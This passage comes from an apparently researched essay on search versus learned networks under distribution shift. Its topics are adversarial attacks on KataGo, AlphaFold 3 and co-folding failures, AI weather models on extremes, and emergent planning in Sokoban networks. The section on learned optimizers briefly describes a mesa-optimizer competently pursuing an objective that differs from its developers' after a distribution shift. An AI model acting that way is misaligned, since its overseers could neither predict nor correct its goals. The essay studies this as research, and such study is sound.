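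All these methods assume that the search has the right rules. Dam, Panaganti and colleagues (2026) point out in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* that this holds in chess and Go but often not in the physical world, where simulators are rough approximations. They developed a search that allows for errors in the simulator's transitions and rewards, and prove that its estimates converge about as fast as those of the standard method. This protects a planner from a moderately wrong model, but it doesn't supply missing facts, such as a road closure that nobody has entered into the map.

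### Extra stones on a Go board

The rules of Go never change, so the search always has a correct simulator. A player can still face unfamiliar positions, and researchers have looked for ones that networks handle badly.

In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022) added one or two stones to positions from recorded Go games, choosing stones that affected neither the best move nor the likely winner. They tested four strong programs, including KataGo, an open-source program trained much like AlphaZero. When the programs played without search, the added stones could make each one blunder in over 90% of the games. With 50 simulations of search, KataGo still chose a losing move in 68% of the games and misjudged who was winning in 58%.

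The results for KataGo show how robustness changed with the search budget:

| Simulations | Wrong move, one added stone | Wrong move, up to two | Wrong evaluation, up to two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (network alone) | 84% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| 10 | 95% | 100% | 95% |
| 25 | 79% | 100% | 89% |
| 50 | 21% | 68% | 58% |

These percentages are out of 19 games, and a game counts if any altered position in it causes a mistake. Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, so the mistakes may be very rare. The table shows how hard it is to remove every weakness, but it provides little evidence of how often KataGo would blunder in a typical strange position.

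The smallest searches were slightly easier to fool than the network alone. Lan and colleagues conclude that a few simulations aren't enough to recover from bad network outputs. At 50 simulations, search clearly helped, and the remaining mistakes were subtler. After seeing the right move, amateur players recognized all the sampled network mistakes, but only 70% of the mistakes made with search.

In one example, KataGo never discovered the right move because its policy network had given that move a tiny prior. Under the PUCT rule with a constant of 1, an untried move's bonus is its prior $p$ times $\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of visits so far. Suppose the search initially scores such a move 0.5 below the leading one. Ignoring the leading move's own bonus, the search tries it only when

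$$p\sqrt{N} > 0.5, \qquad\text{so}\qquad N > \left(\frac{0.5}{p}\right)^{2}.$$

The search first tries a move with a prior of 0.1 after about 25 visits, one with a prior of 0.01 after 2,500, and one with a prior of 0.001 after 250,000. A policy network that wrongly gives a good move a very low prior can therefore prevent any search of ordinary size from trying it.

Lan and colleagues also reduced the errors without search. The network relied too heavily on which move had been played last, so they averaged its output over two different orders of the recent moves. One added stone then caused a wrong move in 58% of games instead of 84%, a lower rate than 25 simulations had achieved. Fixing a network's weakness on unfamiliar inputs may thus take less computation than using search to compensate for it.

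### An opponent that beats KataGo

An adversary has to play legal moves in a real game to reach positions that KataGo misjudges. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs to do this. The best-known one, the cyclic adversary, loses to amateurs but beats KataGo by getting it to form a large ring of stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe until it is too late to save.

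The adversary won all 1,048 games against a version of KataGo that played without search and had a rule to stop it from passing too early. It won 95.7% of games when this version had 4,096 visits per move, well above what KataGo needs to beat the best humans. Without the rule, KataGo lost 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits, 82% at one million and 72% at ten million. The last two figures come from 50 games each. Ten million visits would take over an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

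KataGo's value network usually estimated a win probability above 99% for most of the game. The estimate often collapsed just one move before the adversary captured the ring. Rings of this kind are rare in ordinary games, so self-play did little to train KataGo to judge them.

Wang and colleagues tested whether more search would correct the mistake. A Go expert took ten games that an earlier version of the adversary had won and found the last position in each from which KataGo could still have saved the game. With the original 1,600 visits, KataGo chose a wrong move in all ten positions. It found a correct move in two of them with 5,000 visits, in five with 50,000 and in eight with 500,000.

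The final version of the adversary, which had trained against KataGo with more search, set traps that took more moves to complete. In the games Wang and colleagues sampled, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to prevent it, compared with 6.4 for the earlier version. They also gave KataGo a billion visits in five positions where it had lost with a million, and it still chose a losing move in all five.

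Search corrects a weakness much more easily when the consequences appear sooner. An earlier adversary, trained only against KataGo without search, got KataGo to pass when passing lost the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games against the network alone but only 15% when KataGo had 8 visits. With 32 visits, KataGo was no longer vulnerable. Two consecutive passes end a game of Go, so the search had to look only a couple of moves ahead to reach a finished game, which it could score by the rules without using the value network.

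The two adversaries also show that results depend heavily on how testers choose the unfamiliar situations. Wang and colleagues trained the cyclic adversary against versions of KataGo with up to 131,072 visits, and this training selected for positions that search handles badly. The adversary's win rate is therefore a fair measure of KataGo's worst case, but not of how much search helps in unfamiliar positions generally.

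### Does a larger budget help as much as usual?

Search improves KataGo's results even against the cyclic adversary, but it also makes KataGo much stronger in ordinary games, so the relevant comparison is between the two gains. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) use the term "inference-compute robustness" for the rate at which results against an adversary improve with search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, they measured it for several versions of KataGo that developers had tried to defend.

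KataGo's developers had added examples of ring positions to its training, which worked against the adversaries they knew about. One adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits fell from 65% to 3% after the developers included its positions. But Tseng and colleagues trained a new adversary that won 75% of its games against the improved network. They also ran nine rounds in which KataGo and an adversary took turns training against each other, and the last adversary still won most of its games at 4,096 visits.

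Wang and colleagues estimate that increasing search fifty-fold, from 1,600 to 80,000 visits, adds about 834 Elo points in ordinary games. The table lists the adversaries' results, converted to Elo, beside the gain that rate would give for the same increase in search.

| KataGo network | Adversary's wins at lower budget | At higher budget | Elo gain from more search | Gain expected in ordinary games |
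|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 97.3% at 4,096 | 72% at 10 million | 460 | 1,660 |
| December 2023 | 65% at 4,096 | 27% at 65,536 | 280 | 590 |
| May 2024 | 75% at 4,096 | 56% at 65,536 | 150 | 590 |
| After nine rounds, last adversary | 59% at 4,096 | 42% at 65,536 | 120 | 590 |
| After nine rounds, new adversary | 81% at 512 | 4% at 4,096 | 800 | 440 |

The expected gains are rough estimates, because they come from an older network and extra search may help less at very large budgets. Tseng and colleagues reached a similar result without this extrapolation. They compared each adversary with a copy of the network playing at a fixed search budget, and found that KataGo needed more extra search to overcome the strongest adversaries than to overcome the copy of itself.

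In the first four rows, search helped less against the adversary than in ordinary games, the opposite of what the thesis predicts, but in the last row it helped more. The adversary in that row left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, and KataGo lost by making a blunder that the adversary could punish on the next move. A little extra search was enough to reveal the threat. Another adversary, which got KataGo to give away two stones for no reason, won 91% of games at 512 visits but also did much worse as the search budget grew.

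So the gain from search can rise or fall when positions become unfamiliar. In these cases, it depends on how many moves separate the mistake from a result that the network can't evaluate incorrectly.

### What a search must not share with its network

In principle, enough search would defeat all these adversaries. A move's exploration bonus keeps growing while the search explores other moves, so the search eventually tries every move with a prior above zero. Given unlimited time, it also follows each line of play to the end of the game, where the rules determine the score. The network's estimates then affect only how long the search takes to find the best move.

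That time can be far too long to be useful. Coquelin and Munos analyzed UCT, the ancestor of AlphaZero's search, in *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* (2007). They constructed a tree in which the best reward lies at the end of one path of length $D$, and turning off the path early pays better than turning off later. The right path therefore looks worse and worse until its final step. UCT does find it in the end, but before that it can need a number of simulations that grows at least as fast as

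$$e^{e^{D}}.$$

This expression is about 500 million when $D$ is 3 and about $5 \times 10^{23}$ when $D$ is 4. That is the bound for a modified version of UCT, and the usual version is worse. *Super-Exponential Regret for UCT, AlphaGo and Variants* (2024) extends this kind of result to the search used in AlphaGo. These trees are deliberately extreme, and search does much better in ordinary games of Go. But a ring of stones that the value network rates as safe has a somewhat similar structure, because the moves that save it look wasted until just before the capture.

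A search with a limited budget can correct its network only if it reaches information that the network's mistake doesn't affect. KataGo had the final score when it considered passing. The plain searches in Brick Tic-Tac-Toe could play games out to the end, and Pettet and colleagues kept their search separate from the old values. In the altered mazes, the planner's rule against paths returning to the same square exposed the closed opening, no matter how highly the network rated it.

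The cyclic adversary gives KataGo's search very little of this kind. The policy network directs the search away from the saving moves, and the value network fails to detect the danger in the positions the search does reach. The search also uses KataGo's own policy network to predict the opponent's replies, although the adversary plays quite differently from KataGo. A million more visits mostly add evaluations with the same error, and averaging them removes random noise but not a shared error.

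Using a different network to check the first may not help much either. Tseng and colleagues replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, a different type of network, and trained it from scratch by self-play. An adversary adapted to it won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. The original cyclic adversary, which had never met it, won 2.5% at 512 visits, and had also won a few games against two other Go programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. Human experts have since beaten several programs in the same way. (Tseng and colleagues cite another mixed design, ResTNet, that was more robust on ring positions but still vulnerable.)

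All of these programs learned by playing against themselves, and Tseng and colleagues suspect that this causes their shared weakness. If so, a second network would need a different kind of training, not just a different design, to reliably check the first.

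## What do the failures of AlphaFold and other predictors show?

Chess and Go programs choose moves, so researchers can run the same network with a search and without one. AlphaFold and the new weather models only make predictions. They are still relevant to the test because each replaces an explicit calculation with a learned function, and researchers have checked how well that function works beyond its training data. In some cases, researchers have also run the explicit calculation on the same problems.

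### What AlphaFold computes

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. According to Anfinsen's dogma, this shape has the lowest free energy. In theory, then, one can predict the shape by direct optimization, minimizing this energy. Rosetta, an older program, works this way with a hand-designed energy function. The search is very difficult because a protein has an astronomical number of possible shapes.

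AlphaFold 2, which Jumper, Evans and colleagues introduced in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021), runs no such search. Its network takes the protein's sequence, evolutionarily related sequences, and sometimes the known structures of related proteins, called templates. The related sequences help because when two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one can create pressure for the other to change, so positions that tend to mutate together are probably close together in the folded shape. The network then computes a structure and several confidence scores for it.

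AlphaFold then feeds the predicted structure back in and runs the same network again, usually three times, a process called recycling. Although recycling resembles an optimizer improving its answer step by step, the program never calculates an explicit energy or compares rival structures. Weights learned by comparing predictions with known structures determine each revision, so AlphaFold is an amortized method in Amos's sense.

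AlphaFold 3 and similar co-folding models predict the structure of a protein together with any small molecules that bind to it, called ligands. They start from random atom positions and remove the noise in steps. Many medicines are ligands, so drug developers want to know whether these models have learned why a molecule binds or only where such molecules usually bind.

### Ruined binding sites

Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025), in *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, tested this by mutating a binding site so that its ligand should no longer bind. They used CDK2, a human protein that binds ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells. Eleven of CDK2's amino acids touch the ATP. In one version, they replaced all eleven with glycine, which has almost no side chain, to remove most of the attraction. In another, they used phenylalanine, which is bulky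 and fills the pocket. In the last, they replaced each amino acid with one of very different size and polarity.

They gave the altered sequences to AlphaFold 3, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, Chai-1 and Boltz-1. For comparison, they ran a physics simulation called funnel metadynamics, which moves the ligand in and out of the pocket and estimates how much of the time it would spend inside.

| Binding site | Simulated probability that ATP stays bound | Predictions of the four models |
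|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 61% | All place ATP roughly correctly |
| Glycine | 42% | All keep it in about the same position |
| Phenylalanine | 0% | Two keep it fully inside; the others shift it but stay near the pocket |
| Dissimilar amino acids | 0% | It stays in the original site |

In the last two rows, the simulation produced a much more plausible result than the networks did for the same altered protein. Some of the predicted structures had overlapping atoms. The glycine row is weaker evidence, because ATP also stayed bound in the simulation almost half the time.

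The simulation also casts doubt on an apparent success. When Masters and colleagues added methyl groups to a glucose molecule, which should gradually stop it from binding to its enzyme, Chai-1 moved the glucose out after the first addition, which they describe as the expected response. But in the simulation, glucose stayed bound 81% of the time with one methyl group and 6% of the time with two, so Chai-1 seems to have moved it out too early.

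Three of the four models gave similar results on MEK1, a protein that, unlike CDK2 with ATP, wasn't in their training data. The fourth, RoseTTAFold All-Atom, couldn't place the ligand correctly even in the unaltered protein. Masters and colleagues then ran AlphaFold 3 on 285 complexes from a standard test set. When its confidence was above 80, it put the ligand within 2 ångströms of the natural position in 78% of the unaltered complexes and 42% to 52% of the altered ones. Nobody simulated all 285, so we don't know how many of those ligands should have left the binding site.

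These failures are partly due to the input. If someone changes eleven amino acids in a long chain, a database search will probably return the same related sequences and templates, so most of the network's input is unchanged. But this can't be the whole explanation, because *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance* reports a similar insensitivity in ESMFold, which doesn't use a set of related sequences.

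### Similarity to the training data

Artificially ruined proteins are an extreme test. In *Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods*, Škrinjar, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) instead collected 2,600 real complexes released after September 30, 2021, the training cutoff for AlphaFold 3, Chai-1, Boltz-1 and Protenix. They scored each complex by its similarity to the closest one in the training data. Two complexes counted as similar only if they had similar ligands, positioned similarly in similar pockets.

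All four models became less accurate as similarity to the training data fell. They still usually found the right pocket, and their errors were in the ligand's position inside it. They did better on unfamiliar complexes when the ligand was a very common type, such as a relative of an amino acid, which suggests that limited training data is part of the problem.

These models use a small search. Each produces 25 candidate structures and picks the one with the highest confidence score. Škrinjar and colleagues found that this pick was usually not much better than a random one of the 25. Accuracy rose when they used the true structure to pick the best candidate, but it still fell as targets became less similar to the training data. A perfect scorer would therefore have fixed only part of the problem, because the right answer often wasn't among the candidates.

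The explicit comparator here is docking, which *TEMPL* describes as combining a function that scores a ligand's position with a search for the position that scores best. When Škrinjar and colleagues gave a docking program the protein's true shape and the true location of the pocket, it did about equally well at every level of similarity to the training data, so the unfamiliar complexes weren't physically harder. However, the docking program had information that the networks lacked and that nobody would have before solving the structure in a laboratory. When it used AlphaFold 3's predicted protein instead, its accuracy also fell as similarity fell, and on familiar complexes it did worse than AlphaFold 3 alone.

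Škrinjar and colleagues' most telling baseline used almost no physics. It copied the ligand's position from the closest training complex and adjusted it slightly. On familiar complexes, it performed nearly as well as AlphaFold 3.

Boltz-1x, a newer model that adds physical constraints while it generates a structure, removed most of the overlapping atoms and similar errors, but its accuracy depended on similarity to its training data as much as before. Boltz-2 trained on over 25,000 additional database entries, so more of the test complexes resembled something in its training data, but it did no better on those that didn't. *Molecular docking versus co-folding for protein–peptide pose prediction* describes the same pattern for peptides (short chains of amino acids). Boltz-2 was the most accurate model on complexes that overlapped with its training data and slightly worse than AlphaFold 3 on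 those that didn't.

Docking isn't always more accurate on unfamiliar ligands, either. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* compared docking with co-folding models on a coronavirus enzyme, using many ligands unlike those in the training data. AlphaFold 3 placed the center of the ligand within 2.5 ångströms of its true position in 92% of 489 complexes, Boltz-2 in 91% and Chai-1 in 90%. The docking program DOCK3.7 did so in 80%, although it started from an experimental structure of the enzyme. This measure is lenient, because a ligand can be in the right place but facing the wrong way. The result is still evidence against a general rule that explicit search works better on new molecules.

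### Has AlphaFold learned an energy function?

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, take a more favorable view, suggesting that AlphaFold 2 has learned something like an energy function, which rates how well a sequence fits a shape. They propose that the related sequences solve the search problem by giving the network an approximate starting point, and that its later stages improve the structure from there. They call these stages an "unrolled optimizer", meaning an optimizer whose steps are laid out as layers of a network.

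To test this, they removed the related sequences and gave AlphaFold a candidate structure as a template, hiding which amino acids it contained. If the network had learned to judge shapes, its confidence should be higher for better candidates. Across 133 proteins with thousands of candidates each, the rank correlation between AlphaFold's score and a candidate's true quality averaged 0.925, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy function. AlphaFold could recognize good structures that it couldn't find without a template, when its predictions for these proteins averaged 0.408 in quality on a scale where 1 is perfect.

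AlphaFold had probably been trained on the real structures of many of these proteins. But it also beat every rival scoring method on proteins that were not in its training data, taken from the 2020 prediction contest CASP14.

Roney and Ovchinnikov then built the missing search. One copy of AlphaFold generated a candidate structure and another scored it, and the program repeatedly adjusted the first copy's input to raise the score. This clearly improved the prediction for 50 of 123 proteins compared with ordinary AlphaFold with three rounds of recycling. On others, the search got stuck on poor structures with low scores. The gain came from search, since both methods used the same learned weights and neither was given related sequences. AlphaZero's search uses a value network in a similar way, but to find a move rather than a shape.

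Fold-switching proteins, which have two shapes, are a harder test of the energy hypothesis. Part of their structure changes, sometimes in response to a signal in the cell, so a network that had learned the energies well should be able to find both folds. In *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* (2024), Chakravarty, Schafer and colleagues combined more than 280,000 predictions from several versions of AlphaFold 2 and 3. The predictions succeeded for only 35% of the fold switchers that were probably in the training data, and the researchers attribute some of those successes to memorized structures.

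In *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of fold-switched conformations*, two of the same researchers, Schafer and Porter (2024), addressed this by testing CFold, a version of AlphaFold 2's network trained on fewer structures, on eight fold switchers. They concluded that the original network owed its success to its training set, though the title of the 2025 version, *AlphaFold2's training set powers its predictions of some fold‐switched conformations*, limits this to some of the predictions. According to *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction*, a review from January 2026, deep learning models still tend to predict a single dominant shape.

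*Proteins with alternative folds reveal blind spots in AlphaFold-based protein structure prediction* argues from such failures that AlphaFold relies on sophisticated pattern recognition instead of a learned energy function. The two views may be compatible. A network could be good at rating whole shapes and still fail to detect that a second shape is nearly as stable, especially if nearly all its training examples paired a sequence with only one structure.

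No explicit method has done better on fold switchers at scale. *Fold-switching proteins*, an earlier review, explains that simulating the motion of the atoms takes too much computation unless researchers already know both folds. A program that searched perfectly for the lowest-energy shape would also return only one, because its task is to find a single shape.

### Storms missing from the training data

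Weather models allow a cleaner experiment, because researchers can remove a whole class of events from the training data and retrain. *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports such an experiment with FourCastNet. This network uses the current state of the atmosphere to predict its state a few hours later, and repeats the step to forecast several days. Its training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a physics-based model.

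Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which the air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly the cyclones of Categories 3 to 5. As a control, they trained other networks after removing a random quarter of the data but keeping the strong storms. They tested all the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. The pressure in a Category 5 storm falls below about 970 hectopascals.

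The control networks forecast the intensification fairly well, but the forecasts of the networks that had seen no strong storms barely got below 980 hPa. When these networks started from a very strong storm, they forecast that it would weaken towards the intensities in their training data. They were about as good as the control networks at forecasting ordinary weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of storms, so a standard benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

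Other versions had strong storms removed from their training data for only one ocean. These did much better on Category 5 storms in that ocean, evidently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. Intense storms outside the tropics didn't help in the same way, since different physical processes drive them.

The networks that forecast intense cyclones had seen similar storms in training, and the ones that failed had not. A poor grasp of cyclone physics doesn't explain the difference. Sun and colleagues checked the balance between pressure and wind that holds in a real cyclone, and the forecasts violated it near the storm's center even when the network had trained on all the data, yet that network still forecast intense storms.

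In April 2024, a storm brought 60 millimeters of rain in 12 hours to the area around Dubai, almost twice the highest value for that area in the training data of three AI models. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two of the models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast over 50 millimeters five days ahead. The training data contained equally heavy rain from similar storms in other places, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the models transferred what they had learned from those storms. They found no evidence that the models had extrapolated from weaker storms. The physics-based model of the European weather center, ECMWF, also forecast the storm quite accurately, so neither approach has a clear advantage here.

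### Record heat and hurricanes

In April 2026, physics-based models seemed to have a clear lead in forecasting unprecedented weather. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models such as GraphCast with HRES, ECMWF's high-resolution physics-based forecast. The AI models underestimated how often local records would be broken and by how much, and HRES did better.

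By October, two groups had argued that this comparison was unfair. The AI models were trained to minimize squared error, so they forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose the record is 40°C, and tomorrow is equally likely to reach 36°C or 42°C. The average is 39°C, so a perfect model would never forecast a record, even though it would have the odds right. A single physics-based run follows one possible future, so it would forecast a record half the time. It would catch half of the records and raise a false alarm on half of the other days. A test that counts only the days when records fell misses these false alarms. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that AI models generally rank higher when false alarms count for more than misses.

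A fairer test compares AI models that produce a range of forecasts with probabilities against ECMWF's ensemble, which runs a physics-based model many times from slightly different starting points. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for heat over land in 2022. Of the temperatures that broke local records, 39% to 45% were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for Google's WeatherNext 2. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based ensemble's misses to about the same level, so many of them occurred because its range of forecasts was too narrow. But WeatherNext 2 still predicted the probability of records better than the corrected ensemble.

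The learned model's advantage also didn't shrink as the heat became more extreme. Three days ahead, its error score was 23% lower than the physics-based ensemble's for the hottest tenth of past temperatures and 24% lower for records. This is close to the comparison the test requires.

*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found similar results for four AI systems on heat and cold, and mixed results for wind. It also shows how much such findings depend on the scoring. At the threshold of a heat record, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's two-day advantage came from cases in which no record fell and it had given a record a lower probability. The ranking of some models reversed when the researchers measured them against a different reconstruction of the actual weather. Wessel and colleagues had the same difficulty, but in their study AI models also did better against readings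 from 5,778 weather stations.

As the Dubai storm showed, weather that breaks a local record is often not new to a model trained on data from the whole world, so these results are consistent with the experiment with the missing cyclones. They also show that a learned forecast can succeed when the weather is unprecedented for its location.

Better training data has also improved AI hurricane forecasts, without adding search or planning. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on tropical cyclones. FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than the ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but it underestimated the strongest winds, which the ensemble predicted more accurately. DeepMind trained a later model, WeatherNext Cyclones, on a dedicated cyclone database as well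 as general atmospheric data, and this model overcame the weakness. According to *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (DeepMind, August 2026), it predicts a storm's path more than a day further ahead than the best global models with the same accuracy, and it predicts intensity better than specialized physics-based models such as HAFS. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center have used it since its live run began in June 2025.

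### Simulating, optimizing and planning

The explicit comparators in these cases do different things, and none of them makes plans. A simulator starts from a given state $s$ and calculates what follows, $F(s)$. ECMWF's model does this for the atmosphere and metadynamics does it for a ligand. A direct optimizer looks for the answer with the lowest cost, as Rosetta and docking programs do. A planner looks for the action $a$ whose forecast result is best:

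$$a^{\star} \in \arg\max_{a} U\big(F(s, a)\big),$$

where $U$ measures how desirable a result is. Only the planner does consequentialist reasoning. A docking program that finds the lowest-scoring position for a ligand isn't trying to bring anything about.

*Search for Concepts* keeps the comparison between amortized and direct optimization free of this complication. *Search for Concepts* (2022) is about breaking an image into simple visual elements. An amortized method trains a network to name the elements and their positions in one pass. The alternative is to search, for each image $I$, for the parameters $\theta$ that make the reconstruction $\tilde{I}(\theta)$ match it:

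$$\theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \lVert I - \tilde{I}(\theta)\rVert^{2}.$$

The program also learns the dictionary of elements, alternating between updating it and searching for the parameters of each image. In this study, direct optimization generalized better than the amortized methods, which supports Millidge's claim about the two kinds of optimization. None of these methods chooses actions, so the result is not evidence about where consequentialist reasoning takes place.

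A simulator can become part of something closer to a planner. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) started from Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic in 2022. They used gradient descent through a weather model to find small changes to the starting conditions that would send the storm west into the US East Coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012. The weather model only simulated the storm, while the optimization loop around it selected starting conditions based on the forecasts they produced. If someone could make those small changes to the atmosphere, the same calculation would be a plan for redirecting the storm.

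When AlphaFold 3 still places ATP in a disrupted binding pocket, that is good evidence that its learned function doesn't capture the relevant physics in that case. It isn't evidence that the network lacks consequentialist reasoning, because the task didn't require any. A drug-design program that used AlphaFold 3's predictions to choose which molecule to order from a laboratory would be planning, and it could still choose, with high confidence, one that doesn't bind.

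## Can a network learn to search inside itself?

In most comparisons so far, search was a hand-written program built around a network. Testers could switch it off and treat what remained as a learned policy. But training might produce a network that searches within its own computations. Such a network could handle new situations without an external planner, so good off-distribution performance wouldn't show that a system had one. The gain from adding external search would also be harder to interpret, because the network's score without it would already reflect some search.

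If training often produces internal search, many trained systems weigh consequences for themselves, contrary to the relocated consequentialism thesis.

### Learned optimizers

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through possible weights. If it finds a network that is also an optimizer, the paper calls that network a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below".

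By this definition, behavior alone can't show whether a system is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but only its designer did any searching. Similarly, a network that reliably picks good moves might do no search when it runs, with all the optimization having happened during training.

Hubinger and colleagues expect the difference to matter in new situations. A mesa-optimizer computes its actions from its own objective, so it should keep pursuing that objective competently after a distribution shift, even where it differs from the one its developers trained for.

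Millidge doubted that a network without loops could run a powerful optimizer in one pass, because search explores many branches and usually takes many rounds of proposing and checking options. But Millidge allowed that a model might search across many passes by writing out intermediate results, as reasoning language models do. A commenter replied that nobody knows what architecture direct optimization needs, and that networks without loops can compute a very wide range of functions. The commenter also argued, much as Arbital does, that language models probably do something close to search to imitate people who plan. However, a network might imitate planning well without doing any.

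Millidge's argument limits how much search a network can do in one pass, but a network with 15 layers might still check a few short lines of play in parallel. The argument is much weaker for networks with loops, which can run the same layers repeatedly, and the best evidence of internal planning comes from a network of that kind.

### Sokoban without a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban from reward alone, without a simulator or a search program. The network runs its three main layers three times before each move and carries a memory from one move to the next. It solved 99% of ordinary test levels.

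Guez and colleagues looked for signs of planning in the network's behavior, not its internal workings. In one test, they made the network wait for up to ten steps before its first move, and it solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A fixed mapping from positions to moves would not improve when given the same position again.

They also tested the network off-distribution by adding boxes. It had trained with four, and with seven its performance fell by only 3.5%. A smaller version lost 18.5%, and an earlier system that explicitly simulated future steps had lost 34%. So the system with a built-in way of looking ahead lost the most, which is the opposite of what the thesis predicts, unless the other network was planning internally. (The two systems also differ in other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.)

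External search was still useful on the hardest levels. A larger version of the network solved 80% of them in under 48 minutes, while a tree search guided by a small network solved 94% in 10 hours.

### Reading and changing the plan

The same behavior might come from elaborate heuristics, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked inside a network of the same design in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They used linear probes, simple classifiers that make predictions from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next step onto it, and another predicted which way the player would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board, so the network was representing its future moves before making them. Together, the predictions usually formed routes from boxes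 to targets.

A probe can find information that a network never uses. To check for this, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the network normally took, and a long one. They then changed the network's activations so that the probes would read "never" along the short route and a first step along the long one. When they changed the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8% of the levels where the choice was about the player's route, and the network pushed the box the long way in 80.6% of the levels where the choice was about a box. Similar changes based on random probes worked only 27.8% and 4.1% of the time, respectively. The network's internal plan therefore guides what it does.

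Bush and colleagues also give examples of the network planning off-distribution, in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear during play. A new wall resembles the barrier in Tolman and Honzik's maze, where changing route was the sign of foresight. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the network adapts.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on difficult standard levels. Their probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. When they edited the activations to change the predicted direction, the network's action changed to match 49% of the time. The rate rose to 82.5% when success with any of the three alternative directions counted. The edits seemed to work only when the new push wouldn't obviously ruin the level.

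The player sometimes walks in a circle before touching a box, although every step reduces its reward. The network's internal plan improved faster during these walks than at comparable moments, and forcing the player to wait six steps at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. The network seems to have learned to walk in circles to get more time for planning.

To test larger boards, Taufeeque and colleagues had to replace the network's output layer, which only accepted the training size. The modified network solved 221 of 486 levels within the original size limits (45%), 38 of 203 with one side over the limit (19%) and 64 of 484 with both sides over (13%). The network therefore kept some of its planning ability on boards it could not have trained on, but lost much of it. Size may not be the only reason for the drop, because larger levels can also be harder in other ways.

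None of this establishes that the network searches. It had a plan, but Taufeeque and colleagues concluded, with low confidence, that it didn't choose that plan by comparing several. They couldn't find a stored value for each competing plan, and how long the network needed to wait on a level didn't match how much work the level took a standard search algorithm.

### How the network builds a route

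Some of the same researchers later studied the weights themselves in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025). The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid of numbers laid out like the board. In 59 of them, a high number on a square means the player or a box will move from there in a particular direction. Erasing what these channels had stored from the previous step cut the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 cut it by 10.5%.

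The network starts by marking short pieces of path next to the boxes and targets. Its weights then extend these pieces in each round of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, until they meet. To do this, the weights must encode which square each move leads to, so they contain part of a model of the game.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers. The same weights carry these numbers back along the path that ran into the obstacle, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop. If two routes lead away from the same box, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. In one level, when the researchers cut the connections responsible for this suppression, both routes stayed active.

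The 2025 paper concludes that this network is a mesa-optimizer. It is a borderline case under Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires an explicitly represented objective. The numbers in the channels work somewhat like values, but they don't include the length of a path, even though training penalized every step. The network usually takes the shorter route because the two ends of that route meet sooner, and the researchers were able to use this to make the network take the longer one.

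This counts against a strong version of the thesis even if we don't call it search. The network learned during training to compute where pushes lead and to abandon routes that run into obstacles, but it does this computation for a new level at runtime.

Taufeeque and colleagues also used their findings to get the network, which was trained on 10-by-10 boards, to solve a 40-by-40 level. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept long paths stable. This is only one level, and people had to adjust the weights, but it shows that a network's method can be more general than its unaided performance suggests. A network that does plan could fail on a large board because its weights are badly calibrated.

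### Look-ahead in a chess network

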